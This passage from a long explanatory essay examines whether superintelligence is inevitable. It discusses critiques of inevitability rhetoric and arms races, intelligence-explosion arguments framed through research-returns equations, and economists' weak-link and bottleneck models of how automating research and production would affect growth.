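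Another reply to Sutton's premise that humanity is divided is that people's ability to act together can grow. They have built larger and more capable institutions over time, and new technology, including AI, might help them forecast dangers, negotiate and check that others are keeping their promises. A civilisation that was good at this could choose which technologies to develop. But such institutions might take a century to build, and ASI might take only a few years. The reply is much more persuasive if people can slow AI down in the meantime, which already requires some ability to act together.

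### Who gains from talk of inevitability

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan argues that the companies building AI benefit when people think superintelligence is inevitable. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He notes that since the mid-20th century forecasters have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is close enough to justify enormous investment and far enough away to put off accountability. Warnings of catastrophe can also serve these companies by making them look like humanity's indispensable guardians. The warnings also distract from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers.

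Drago makes a narrower charge, that Mechanize is recruiting and wants engineers to think its goal is certain. He says people who truly believed it was certain wouldn't need to do anything to bring it about. But people can be sure of an outcome and still want it sooner, or want to be the ones who profit.

People who benefit from a claim may still be right, though it's sensible to check the claim with someone else. Vinge argued for inevitability decades before today's leading AI companies existed, so they didn't invent the idea to sell their products. Critics have interests too. Drago, for example, co-founded Workshop Labs, which makes the kind of worker-assisting AI he recommends.

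### How belief can bring the outcome about

O'Sullivan also describes how the prophecy could be self-fulfilling. Investors put money into AGI because it seems near, researchers go where the money is, and governments hold off regulating to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other approaches to AI then lose staff and funding, which makes AGI look even more like the only possible future. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

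Believing that ASI is inevitable can also narrow the options people consider. According to *On Inevitability*, AI executives who think ASI is certain conclude that they had better build it first, and national-security officials conclude that they have to beat China. Safety researchers look for a way to make ASI go well, and may never ask what they should do if there isn't one.

How much a country's expectations about its rival matter depends on which game the two are in. In the 5 percent column of the table, A does best by building whatever it expects of B, so changing its expectations wouldn't change its choice. In the 20 percent column, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Two governments that would both prefer to refrain will both build if each is convinced the other will, and each will see the other's preparations as proof that it was right. *Superintelligence and the Triple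 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington seems to be promoting the story of a race to ASI. If that is correct, the United States could draw another country into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

Determinists reply that a person or company that abstains changes only who builds the technology. Barnett and colleagues describe the choice as one between hastening the revolution and waiting for others to start it. They may well be right about an easily replaced engineer. But if joining hastens the work, abstaining must delay it, and a delay could be valuable if it gave people time to make ASI safer or reach an agreement. The reply also doesn't apply if rivals abstain together, since nobody is then left to replace them.

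Some people are also hard to replace, which is why companies bid so much for them. Drago reports that Meta offered one AI researcher $1 billion and, when the researcher refused, reportedly added another $500 million.

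## The case that automating intelligence automates progress

Companies bid this much because outstanding AI researchers are scarce, and the case for automated progress starts with the idea that machines could end that scarcity. The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought that machine would probably arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

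Good's conclusion needs a premise he didn't state, that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. Suppose the first machine takes one year to design a better one, its successor takes two years, and the one after that takes four. Every machine is better than its designer, but progress slows because the problems get harder faster than the machines get better at solving them. Chalmers's proportionality thesis was one attempt to fill this gap. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, treats the problem as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much intelligence a machine gains by using what it already has to improve itself.

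Good also compared his machine with a single person. Thousands of people work on improving AI, and one machine that outdid each of them might still achieve less than all of them together. Modern versions of the argument therefore rely on running a great many machines.

### Copies, speed and shared knowledge

Each human researcher needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education, but once a company has trained an AI researcher, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, when a leading AI company at the time of writing employed a few hundred. The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. A million copies might each work 100 times as fast as a human, doing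 a year's thinking in under four days.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) get a smaller number by another method. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about a million billion calculations a second. If AI software matched the brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. Software that needed 100 times as much computing as a brain would cut the number to 100,000, which is still far more than the few hundred researchers a leading AI company had in 2024. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly concludes that automated AI researchers would soon outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude.

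As research has drawn in a larger share of the population, the average ability of researchers may have fallen. A company that uses AI as researchers can avoid this by copying the best one every time. New copies can start with everything an earlier copy had learned, can read the same code and experiment logs without years of training, and won't leave to start a competing company.

The copies would also share blind spots. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Trammell says groups of AI systems currently vary much less in their thinking than human teams of the same size, but he expects developers to fix this eventually.

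### The research equation

Economists have a standard equation for how research turns into progress. For AI software, let *A* be its efficiency and *L* the amount of research labour, measured in researchers. Then:

Rate of improvement in A = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant *c* sets the units, and the exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of improvement. If λ is 0.6, the same doubling raises the pace by only about 52 percent, because some of the new researchers will try ideas that others are already trying.

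The exponent β (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the proportional growth rate:

Growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by about 24 percent each time efficiency doubles. Many technologies have improved steadily only because the number of human researchers has kept growing. If that number grows by 10 percent a year, growth in *A* eventually settles at λ/β times 10 percent. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research effort.

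Automation changes the equation by making research labour depend on the software. If *C* is the computing power available for running AI researchers, then *L* = *C* × *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting this into the last equation gives:

Growth rate of A = c × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With the stock of chips fixed, only *A* can change. If λ is greater than β, which is the premise missing from Good's argument, then *r* is above 1 and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows down.

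A better model may be both more intelligent and cheaper to run. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) account for both by converting intelligence into efficiency. Any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies counts as one doubling.

### Two worked cases

The values below are illustrative, and in both cases the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

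| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12.9 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 15.8 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 24 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 13.9 years |

When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before, so an endless series of doublings would fit into about 7.7 years. When *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing but never stops.

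Nothing real can double forever, so *r* must eventually fall below 1 as the software nears some limit. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect any acceleration to be one part of an S-shaped curve. They give the human population as an example. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, bringing it to 6.4 billion in 2000. More people produced more ideas about growing food, and the extra food supported still more people. Growth has since slowed, largely because people chose to have fewer children, so a feedback loop can also weaken for reasons unrelated to physical limits.

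AI software may be far from its limit. By one rough measure, language models use about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does by adulthood. If software could match the brain's efficiency, that gap alone would leave room for almost 17 doublings in efficiency. In the accelerating case, these would take just under seven years, and the last would take about six weeks.

### The initial jump in research labour

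The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates once machines have taken over the research, but not how fast it is at the start. Suppose *r* is 0.8, λ is 0.4, and automation suddenly multiplies research labour by 1,000. Progress becomes about 16 times faster, so the first doubling takes about three weeks instead of a year, and the first ten take less than 11 months instead of almost 14 years. That would be an intelligence explosion in the usual loose sense, even though each doubling takes longer than the last.

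Aschenbrenner relies partly on a jump of this kind. He expects research effort to increase about a millionfold, which he thinks would probably outweigh diminishing returns for a long time. But he expects progress to be only about ten times faster, mainly because the researchers would have to share limited computing power for experiments. In the research equation, a tenfold speed-up from a millionfold increase in effort means λ is about 0.17. If λ stayed that low, progress would keep accelerating only if β were lower still.

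Aschenbrenner credits James Bradbury with the best objection he has heard. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, so if extra researchers sped up progress that much, academics should be contributing more to the leading companies' progress than they do. Part of the answer may be that academics have much less computing power and can't see the companies' unpublished results. Automated researchers inside a company would see those results but still have to share its computing power.

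The equation may also be wrong for very large numbers of researchers. It implies that enough of them could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers would double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. He argues that there is a limit to how much research labour, human or machine, can be useful at any one time.

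Better technology can raise the ceiling. An accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents lets one project make use of more computing power. What happens after automation depends on how fast such tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research labour grows, the ceiling never matters and the standard equation holds.
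- If they improve more slowly than research labour grows but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but it comes more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Two features of AI research could keep the ceiling low. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and adding chips doesn't shorten that sequence. A million researchers also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating each other's work. Sharing knowledge should make this much easier for AI systems than for people, but Trammell expects that to raise the ceiling once, by a large amount, rather than remove it.

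Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to inferring one, and especially its date, from past values of *r*. In his model too, the loop won't explode on fixed inputs if *r* is below 1, but an *r* above 1 doesn't guarantee that it will. Hardly anyone has measured how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem to see at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate work.

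### A century in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, extends the argument from AI software to all technology. They think it more likely than not that AI will bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, unless people agree to slow AI down. If the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 had come ten times as fast, about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and people would have walked on the moon in 1929.

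MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that running AI at a given level of ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and that the computing power available for running it grows 2.5-fold. AI research effort could therefore grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. They describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster, which is the ratio of the yearly growth rates (2,400 percent to 4 percent). By the same estimates, AI effort would double about 80 times as often as human effort. If costs fell only fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues treat as a minimum, AI effort would still grow about tenfold a year.

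This growth makes little difference while AI does a small part of the world's research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match total human research effort within two decades, and possibly much sooner. After that, almost all further growth in research effort would come from AI.

They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. At 4 percent a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold over a century anyway, to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Making the same discoveries ten times as fast takes at least ten times as much effort again, which brings the total to at least 500-fold. If λ is only 0.5, a tenfold speed-up takes 100 times the effort, and the total becomes 5,000-fold.

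Their conservative scenario easily exceeds either threshold. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that there is no software feedback loop, so AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. Over ten years, that multiplies it by about ten million. A modest error in λ therefore wouldn't make the sceptic right, but a ceiling like the one Trammell describes might, because most of the added effort would then contribute nothing useful.

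Most sciences also need physical experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of these, such as trials of new drugs in people, are hard to speed up. To allow for this, they require ten times as much research effort, which is still far less than the conservative scenario provides. They think researchers could then spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, reanalyse old data and replace many experiments with simulations. Scarce equipment would also become more valuable, so people would build more of it.

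The tenfold allowance is a guess, and it assumes that more thought can always make up for fewer experiments. Economists who model research as a series of weak links reject that assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. Whether this would count as a century of progress depends on what people value, and it might not count for a patient waiting for a cure or a general whose new weapon existed only as a design.

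### Technological and economic loops

Better AI can speed up its own improvement through hardware as well as software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips, or controls robots that build more chips. Ignoring obstacles such as regulation, they estimate the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for chip production. They estimate about 90 percent for all three together, because the returns from the loops add up. If software contributed returns (*r*) of 0.8 and chip design another 0.5, the total of 1.3 would be enough for acceleration, although neither would be enough alone. But the loops could also fail together, because all three would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to help little with research.

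*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts such loops into a model of the whole economy. In the technological loop, advances in one field help research in others. For example, better chips help software researchers, whose software then helps chip designers. In the economic loop, better technology makes the economy richer, and people invest some of the extra income in chips, laboratories and other research equipment. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

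A simpler model from Trammell and Korinek shows how the economic loop can make growth speed up when it would otherwise slow down. Suppose machines do all the research, but producing goods still requires people. Let total output be *A* × *K*^α, where *A* now stands for technology in general, *K* is the stock of machines and other capital, and α is a third. Doubling *A* doubles output at first. People then invest part of the extra output in more capital, which raises output again, and eventually both output and capital are about 2.8 times as large (2 to the power 1.5). The condition for accelerating growth therefore changes from λ > β to 1.5 × λ > β. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, growth would slow down without this extra investment but speeds up with it, because 1.5 × 0.4 is 0.6, which is greater than 0.5.

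Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. When they automated all software research and just 5 percent of work in other sectors, the simulated economy reached a singularity within six years. Growth can't become infinite in reality, so the result is best read as growth accelerating until something outside the model stops it. They found that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if further tasks are automated quickly enough.

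Fully automating software research is a much larger requirement than the 5 percent, since it includes choosing which problems to work on. The six-year figure also depends on recent trends continuing under conditions nobody has seen. The simulation therefore supports the claim that if machines take over all of one field, the rest of the economy may need surprisingly little automation for growth to take off.

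### Automating research and automating production

Trammell and Korinek find that automating the production of goods would raise economic growth under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research alone might not. Today a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to operate them. If machines could do all the work, including making more machines, this shortage would disappear. Suppose that each year the economy produces goods worth as much as all its machines, and that people invest half of that output in new machines. If machines never wore out, the economy would grow by 50 percent a year, even with no new inventions. If research kept improving the machines, growth would be faster than exponential.

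Scarce land and minerals would slow this down, but perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources at less than 5 percent. In their model with a 5 percent share, steady growth is 20 times the rate of technological improvement, compared with about 1.5 times today. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, growth would rise from about 1.5 percent to 20 percent.

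Automating research alone leaves people doing the production. Extra research then raises output per worker, so the economy can pay for more machine researchers, but each further advance is harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate λ/β at about a third for the American economy as a whole. The economic loop multiplies this by 1.5 in the simpler model, which brings it only to a half. With a constant population, growth would eventually slow. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology from about 0.33 percent a year to 0.5 percent.

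Automating research would still produce a burst of rapid growth first. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2 percent of American GDP, so companies could multiply their research effort many times before the cost became a serious constraint. Trammell and Korinek also give reasons why *r* might be higher for automated research. Computers and software seem to have improved much faster, relative to research effort, than technology in general. AI systems can also grow in size, not just number, and a large one might consider combinations of ideas too big for any human brain. If the average ability of human researchers fell as research expanded, correcting for that decline raises the economy-wide estimate of *r* from a third to about three fifths, which is still below 1.

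Economic incentives could hold research back even if *r* were above 1. A company pays to develop a better product because it expects to profit before a rival releases a superior one. If rivals' machines could develop a superior product within a week, the company might never recover its costs, so fewer companies would pay for the research. This would deter companies that sell competing products more than it would deter governments or companies improving AI for their own use.

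All this leaves the claim that automating intelligence would automate progress largely intact, since machines could drive most progress even if it were only modestly faster. It weakens the further claim that growth would explode. Explosive growth would require automated research to have higher returns than research has had across the economy, or to lead to automated production. Trammell and Korinek consider the second route plausible, because machine researchers could work on better robots, and a temporary burst of invention might last long enough to produce them.

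They also argue that production will probably become fully automated eventually, even without a burst. Suppose a robot that could do any job cost $500,000 a year to run and never got cheaper. If the average worker earned $60,000 and wages rose by 2 percent a year, the robot would become cheaper than the worker after about 107 years. This argument doesn't show that full automation will come soon, and it assumes that governments allow the robots.

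The distinction between research and production also supports the idea that cheap human-level machines might be a good substitute for ASI. Much of the growth in these models comes from machines that do ordinary jobs and build more machines, which requires AGI and good robots but not ASI. A country that automated its factories but chose not to build ASI could still grow very quickly.

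## The case that intelligence is only one input to progress

Many economists doubt that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments to the extent that MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument requires. They argue that progress needs many things at once, such as ideas, experiments, materials, practical skill and customers, and that whichever is scarcest limits how fast progress can go. If intelligence became almost free, the things that stayed scarce would become more valuable.

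Radiology is a small example. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than there were then, and that they earn more. He argues that radiologists do much more than read scans, so a machine that reads scans can make the rest of their work more valuable. Pay falls when a machine can do the whole job, and he expects this to happen to Uber drivers.

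### Kelly on "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly believes that inventions are inevitable, but not that a superintelligence would produce them all at once. In a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium, he called the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." He expanded on this in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading every published paper and thinking hard, he wrote, because the papers don't contain enough data. Getting more means experimenting on living cells, which takes days, months or years, and nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

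Kelly thought simulations would help only up to a point. A simulation runs faster than the real process only because it leaves something out. People then have to check whether the omission matters, and they can do that only as fast as the real process runs.

Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science but didn't estimate by how much. He probably also underrated what very clever physicists could find in old data. Elsewhere in the essay he argued that no general-purpose AI could outperform specialised systems. That claim has held up poorly now that general-purpose models write software and help prove famous theorems, but his point about experiments doesn't depend on it.

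The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argued in the Taipei Times in 2026 that practical know-how is also scarce. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to see Henry Ford's factories because no blueprint contained the routines and daily problem-solving that made them work. Frey also argues that for AGI to be humanity's last invention, it would have to outperform people who are using AGI, not just people without it. That standard is harder to meet, but machines would meet it once people added nothing to what AGI could do alone.

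### A production function with weak links

In 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, despite its excellent engines, because a rubber seal called an O-ring had stiffened in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer later built a theory of production on the idea that one failed part can ruin the whole, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a version of that theory to study automation.

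In their model, the economy produces output by combining many tasks. Either people or machines can do a given task, and it makes no difference which. But one task can't easily replace another, so the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), is below 1. If *Y₁*, *Y₂* and so on are the amounts of each task that get done, total output is:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

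The formula is much simpler when σ is one half:

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …

Suppose there are two tasks and the economy produces 2 units of each. Then 1/*Y* is ½ + ½, so total output, *Y*, is 1. If machines make output of the first task unlimited, its term drops to zero, 1/*Y* is ½, and total output is 2.

Real tasks differ in importance, which Jones and Tonetti measure by the share of spending that goes to them. If tasks with a share *s* become unlimited and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by 1/(1−*s*) when σ is one half. For other values of σ, the multiplier is that number raised to the power σ/(1−σ). This table gives some examples:

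| Share of spending on the unlimited tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so when σ is one half, free and unlimited software would make the country only about 2 percent richer. Most of the gain from automation comes when nearly all of the economy is automated. In the middle column, automating the first half of the economy doubles output, while going from 98 to 99 percent raises output from 50 times its original level to 100 times, a slightly larger increase than the first 98 percent produced.

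Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and estimate that work a person could do remotely on a computer accounts for about a third of GDP. With those values, unlimited amounts of such work would raise output by only about 19 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of the published version of Charles Jones's essay, also gives 19 percent, but for cognitive labour worth half of all inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

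These figures assume that the displaced office workers do nothing else. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be about 48 percent. That is more than twice the headline figure, though still small for a world with free and unlimited thinking. Jones and Tonetti's longer simulations do let people change jobs.

### Evidence that tasks are hard to replace

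Economists usually estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as a whole at 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower, because these broader estimates include the effect of companies automating tasks.

They also look at what businesses pay for computers. In the United States, the share of business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would probably have grown.

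American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet. An ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but as Charles Jones points out, its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Another possible explanation for the steady growth, which Jones also mentions, is that it would have slowed without these inventions. AI might likewise keep growth at 2 percent for a few more decades.

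### What automation has done since 1950

Jones and Tonetti wanted to find out how much automation contributed to past growth, but no record existed of which tasks machines did in each decade, so they had ChatGPT create one. They asked it to list 100 to 150 tasks essential to each industry, such as assembling engines or fitting windscreens, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and about 81 percent in 2023.

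Combining the record with official statistics, Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. They also calculate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the ones they already did, at least 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity (the part of output that extra workers and equipment don't explain) would have disappeared. Progress would have stalled because tasks that keep getting cheaper take up less and less of total spending, so further improvements to them hardly matter. For example, if a farm's fruit is still picked by hand, further improvements to its tractor add little to the harvest.

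This finding partly supports the automated-progress claim, since it implies that machines have been the main source of productivity growth for decades. But that growth came from using machines for new tasks, and it would have been small if they had only become superb at the old ones.

The weakest part of the analysis is the ChatGPT record, which Jones and Tonetti called the key "weak link" in their results in a January 2026 draft. The March version includes a test in which machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. The minimum advantage of machines over people then falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the table gives no figure for the growth lost by freezing automation. The 87 percent also depends on σ. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen if automation had been frozen.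 The spread of machines to new tasks seems to have been important, but its exact share of growth is very uncertain.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research, which leads to more ideas.

In one simulation, machines keep improving as they have across private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are about 13 percent richer than they would be with steady growth. In the other, every industry behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. The second simulation begins in 2020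 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the historical average, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast.

A single number measures the strength of the feedback. As with *r* in the research equation, growth can explode if this number is above 1. It is about 2.06 in the computer simulation and 0.95 in the slower one. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually reach about 19 percent a year, but only after a very long time. In the January draft, the number for the slower simulation was above 1. Revising it to below 1 changed incomes in 2060 by only about 5 percent. Over the next few decades, the threshold probably matters less than how fast machines take over new tasks.

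AI could become dangerous quickly even if economic growth stays slow. In the abstract of his essay, Charles Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harms forward, because breaking one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to GDP, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Governments could also use it against each other, so they would still have military reasons to want superintelligence even if the economic benefits came slowly.

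### The marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei has suggested that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given problem and how quickly. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, turned this into a model of research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The returns depend on three things:

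- the share of research tasks that machines can do
- how productive they are at those tasks, relative to their cost
- how strong the bottlenecks are, or in other words how hard it is for one task to make up for another

The model assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it as well as possible. If the elasticity between tasks is one half and AI becomes infinitely good at everything it does, the speed-up is 1/*u*², where *u* is the share of the original budget that went to tasks AI can't do. The share is squared because there are two gains. The AI's tasks no longer limit progress, and the laboratory can move the money it spent on them to the remaining tasks.

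In Jones's main example, a third of the budget goes to machines of all kinds and the rest goes to people. Making the machines infinitely productive leaves *u* at two thirds, so research becomes only 2.25 times as fast. If AI can do only half of the machines' work, because the other half needs equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, research becomes 1.44 times as fast.

Automating the tasks people do makes a much bigger difference. If perfect machines take over a quarter of the human tasks as well as all the machine tasks, research goes four times as fast. If they take over 90 percent, it goes 225 times as fast. However capable machines are, they can't make research ten times as fast until they do slightly more than half of the human tasks. If they do 80 percent, they need to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines to reach that speed. A highly intelligent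 system confined to a data centre could therefore speed up research less than a competent one that can also run the laboratory.

Drug development is an example of this. Researchers find a mutation that causes a disease, work out the structure and function of the relevant protein, and design a compound that acts on it without serious side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. Suppose a company spends 5 percent of its budget on protein structure, 25 percent on other analysis and design, and 70 percent on physical testing. If an AI made protein structures free, *u* would be 0.95 and drug development would go only about 11 percent faster. (Jones makes a similar point about AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures and won its creators a Nobel Prize.) If AI made all the analysis and design free, drug development would go roughly twice as fast. To make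 it ten times as fast, machines would also have to do more than half of the physical testing, or make it unnecessary.

A mathematics department that spent only 2 percent of its budget on things AI couldn't do could speed up by a factor of 2,500. Jones expects gains to vary by field in this way, from potentially enormous in pure mathematics and software to modest in drug development and particle physics. The spending shares in these two examples are invented, but researchers could measure real ones. PaperBench, for instance, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 small tasks, and in 2025 the best AI system managed 21 percent of the work. That score is now out of date, but the same method would work for newer systems and other fields.

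The evidence for strong bottlenecks in research is suggestive. Jones and a colleague, Mohammad Ahmadpoor, studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical elasticity of about one half. But they inferred it from how much the weaker members of a team hold back the stronger ones, and machines might combine differently. Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

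The model's speed-ups seem too large for the economy as a whole for two other reasons. They are initial speed-ups, which may fade as ideas get harder to find. The economy also combines the results of many fields, so it can have bottlenecks even when some fields have none. On the other hand, the speed-ups could be too small because the model keeps the budget fixed, and companies would probably spend more on research if each dollar achieved more. Jones adds that progress doesn't have to become ten times as fast to be important. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards would be nearly 50 times as high after 150 years, compared with about 15 times as high without the increase.

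### Is the past a good guide?

Jones and Tonetti base their simulations on data ending in 2023 at the latest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that information from the last few years should change people's expectations. AI may alter quantities that the model treats as fixed, such as how easily scientists build on earlier work. The model also lumps all ideas together, so it can't represent AI software that improves itself faster than everything else improves.

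This last omission is serious if better software leads to machines that can do new kinds of work. Otherwise it may not matter much, because in the static calculation even infinitely good software adds only a few percent to GDP.

The blogger Bayesian Investor argued in July 2026 that AI has broken the old trend. Earlier machines did one job each, so engineers had to automate tasks one at a time, whereas a general-purpose system can learn many. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario in Charles Jones's May 2026 slides. The blogger attributes nearly all of the difference to when such robots arrive, and thinks σ will stop mattering once people are no longer the weak link. But σ would still determine how much a shortage of something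 else, such as energy, held back the rest of the economy.

Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 robot race. This is good evidence that a machine can take decades to go from impressive to dependable. But driving is a single task that engineers worked on mostly in isolation, so it is weaker evidence of how fast a general-purpose robot would learn its next hundred tasks.

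### Getting around a weak link

People can sometimes redesign work so they no longer need the task that holds them back. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building as an example of a job that people will probably do for decades. But if electricians became the main obstacle to better housing, builders could put up more factory-made homes with the wiring already in place. The model allows for new ways of doing a task, as when farmers moved from hand tools to ploughs and then to satellite-guided tractors, but it doesn't allow people to drop the task altogether.

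Coey adds that inventors would concentrate on the weak links, because fixing those would be the most profitable. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task at once, and the hardest tasks always stay the hardest. In reality, if a single task were holding back a trillion-dollar industry, a large part of the world's research effort might go into removing that bottleneck.

Machines can also help people with a task without replacing them, as an AI assistant may help a nurse look after more patients. In the Jones and Tonetti model, however, a better machine never makes a person better at a task. Coey suggests changing the model to allow for such help, and also to count AI systems as a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment. These AI workers would remove a bottleneck only if they could do the tasks that cause it, so many of them would need robot bodies.

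Some tasks may stay human because people prefer a human to do them. Jones and Tonetti mention teaching a kindergarten class, comforting a patient with dementia and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor replies that industry could keep expanding without any of these. Both could be right, since people who could buy manufactured goods for almost nothing might spend most of their income on care and entertainment. GDP would then grow slowly, as Jones and Tonetti predict, while factories, laboratories and weapons improved very fast. Those improvements matter more than GDP growth to the claim that automating intelligence would automate progress.

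### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

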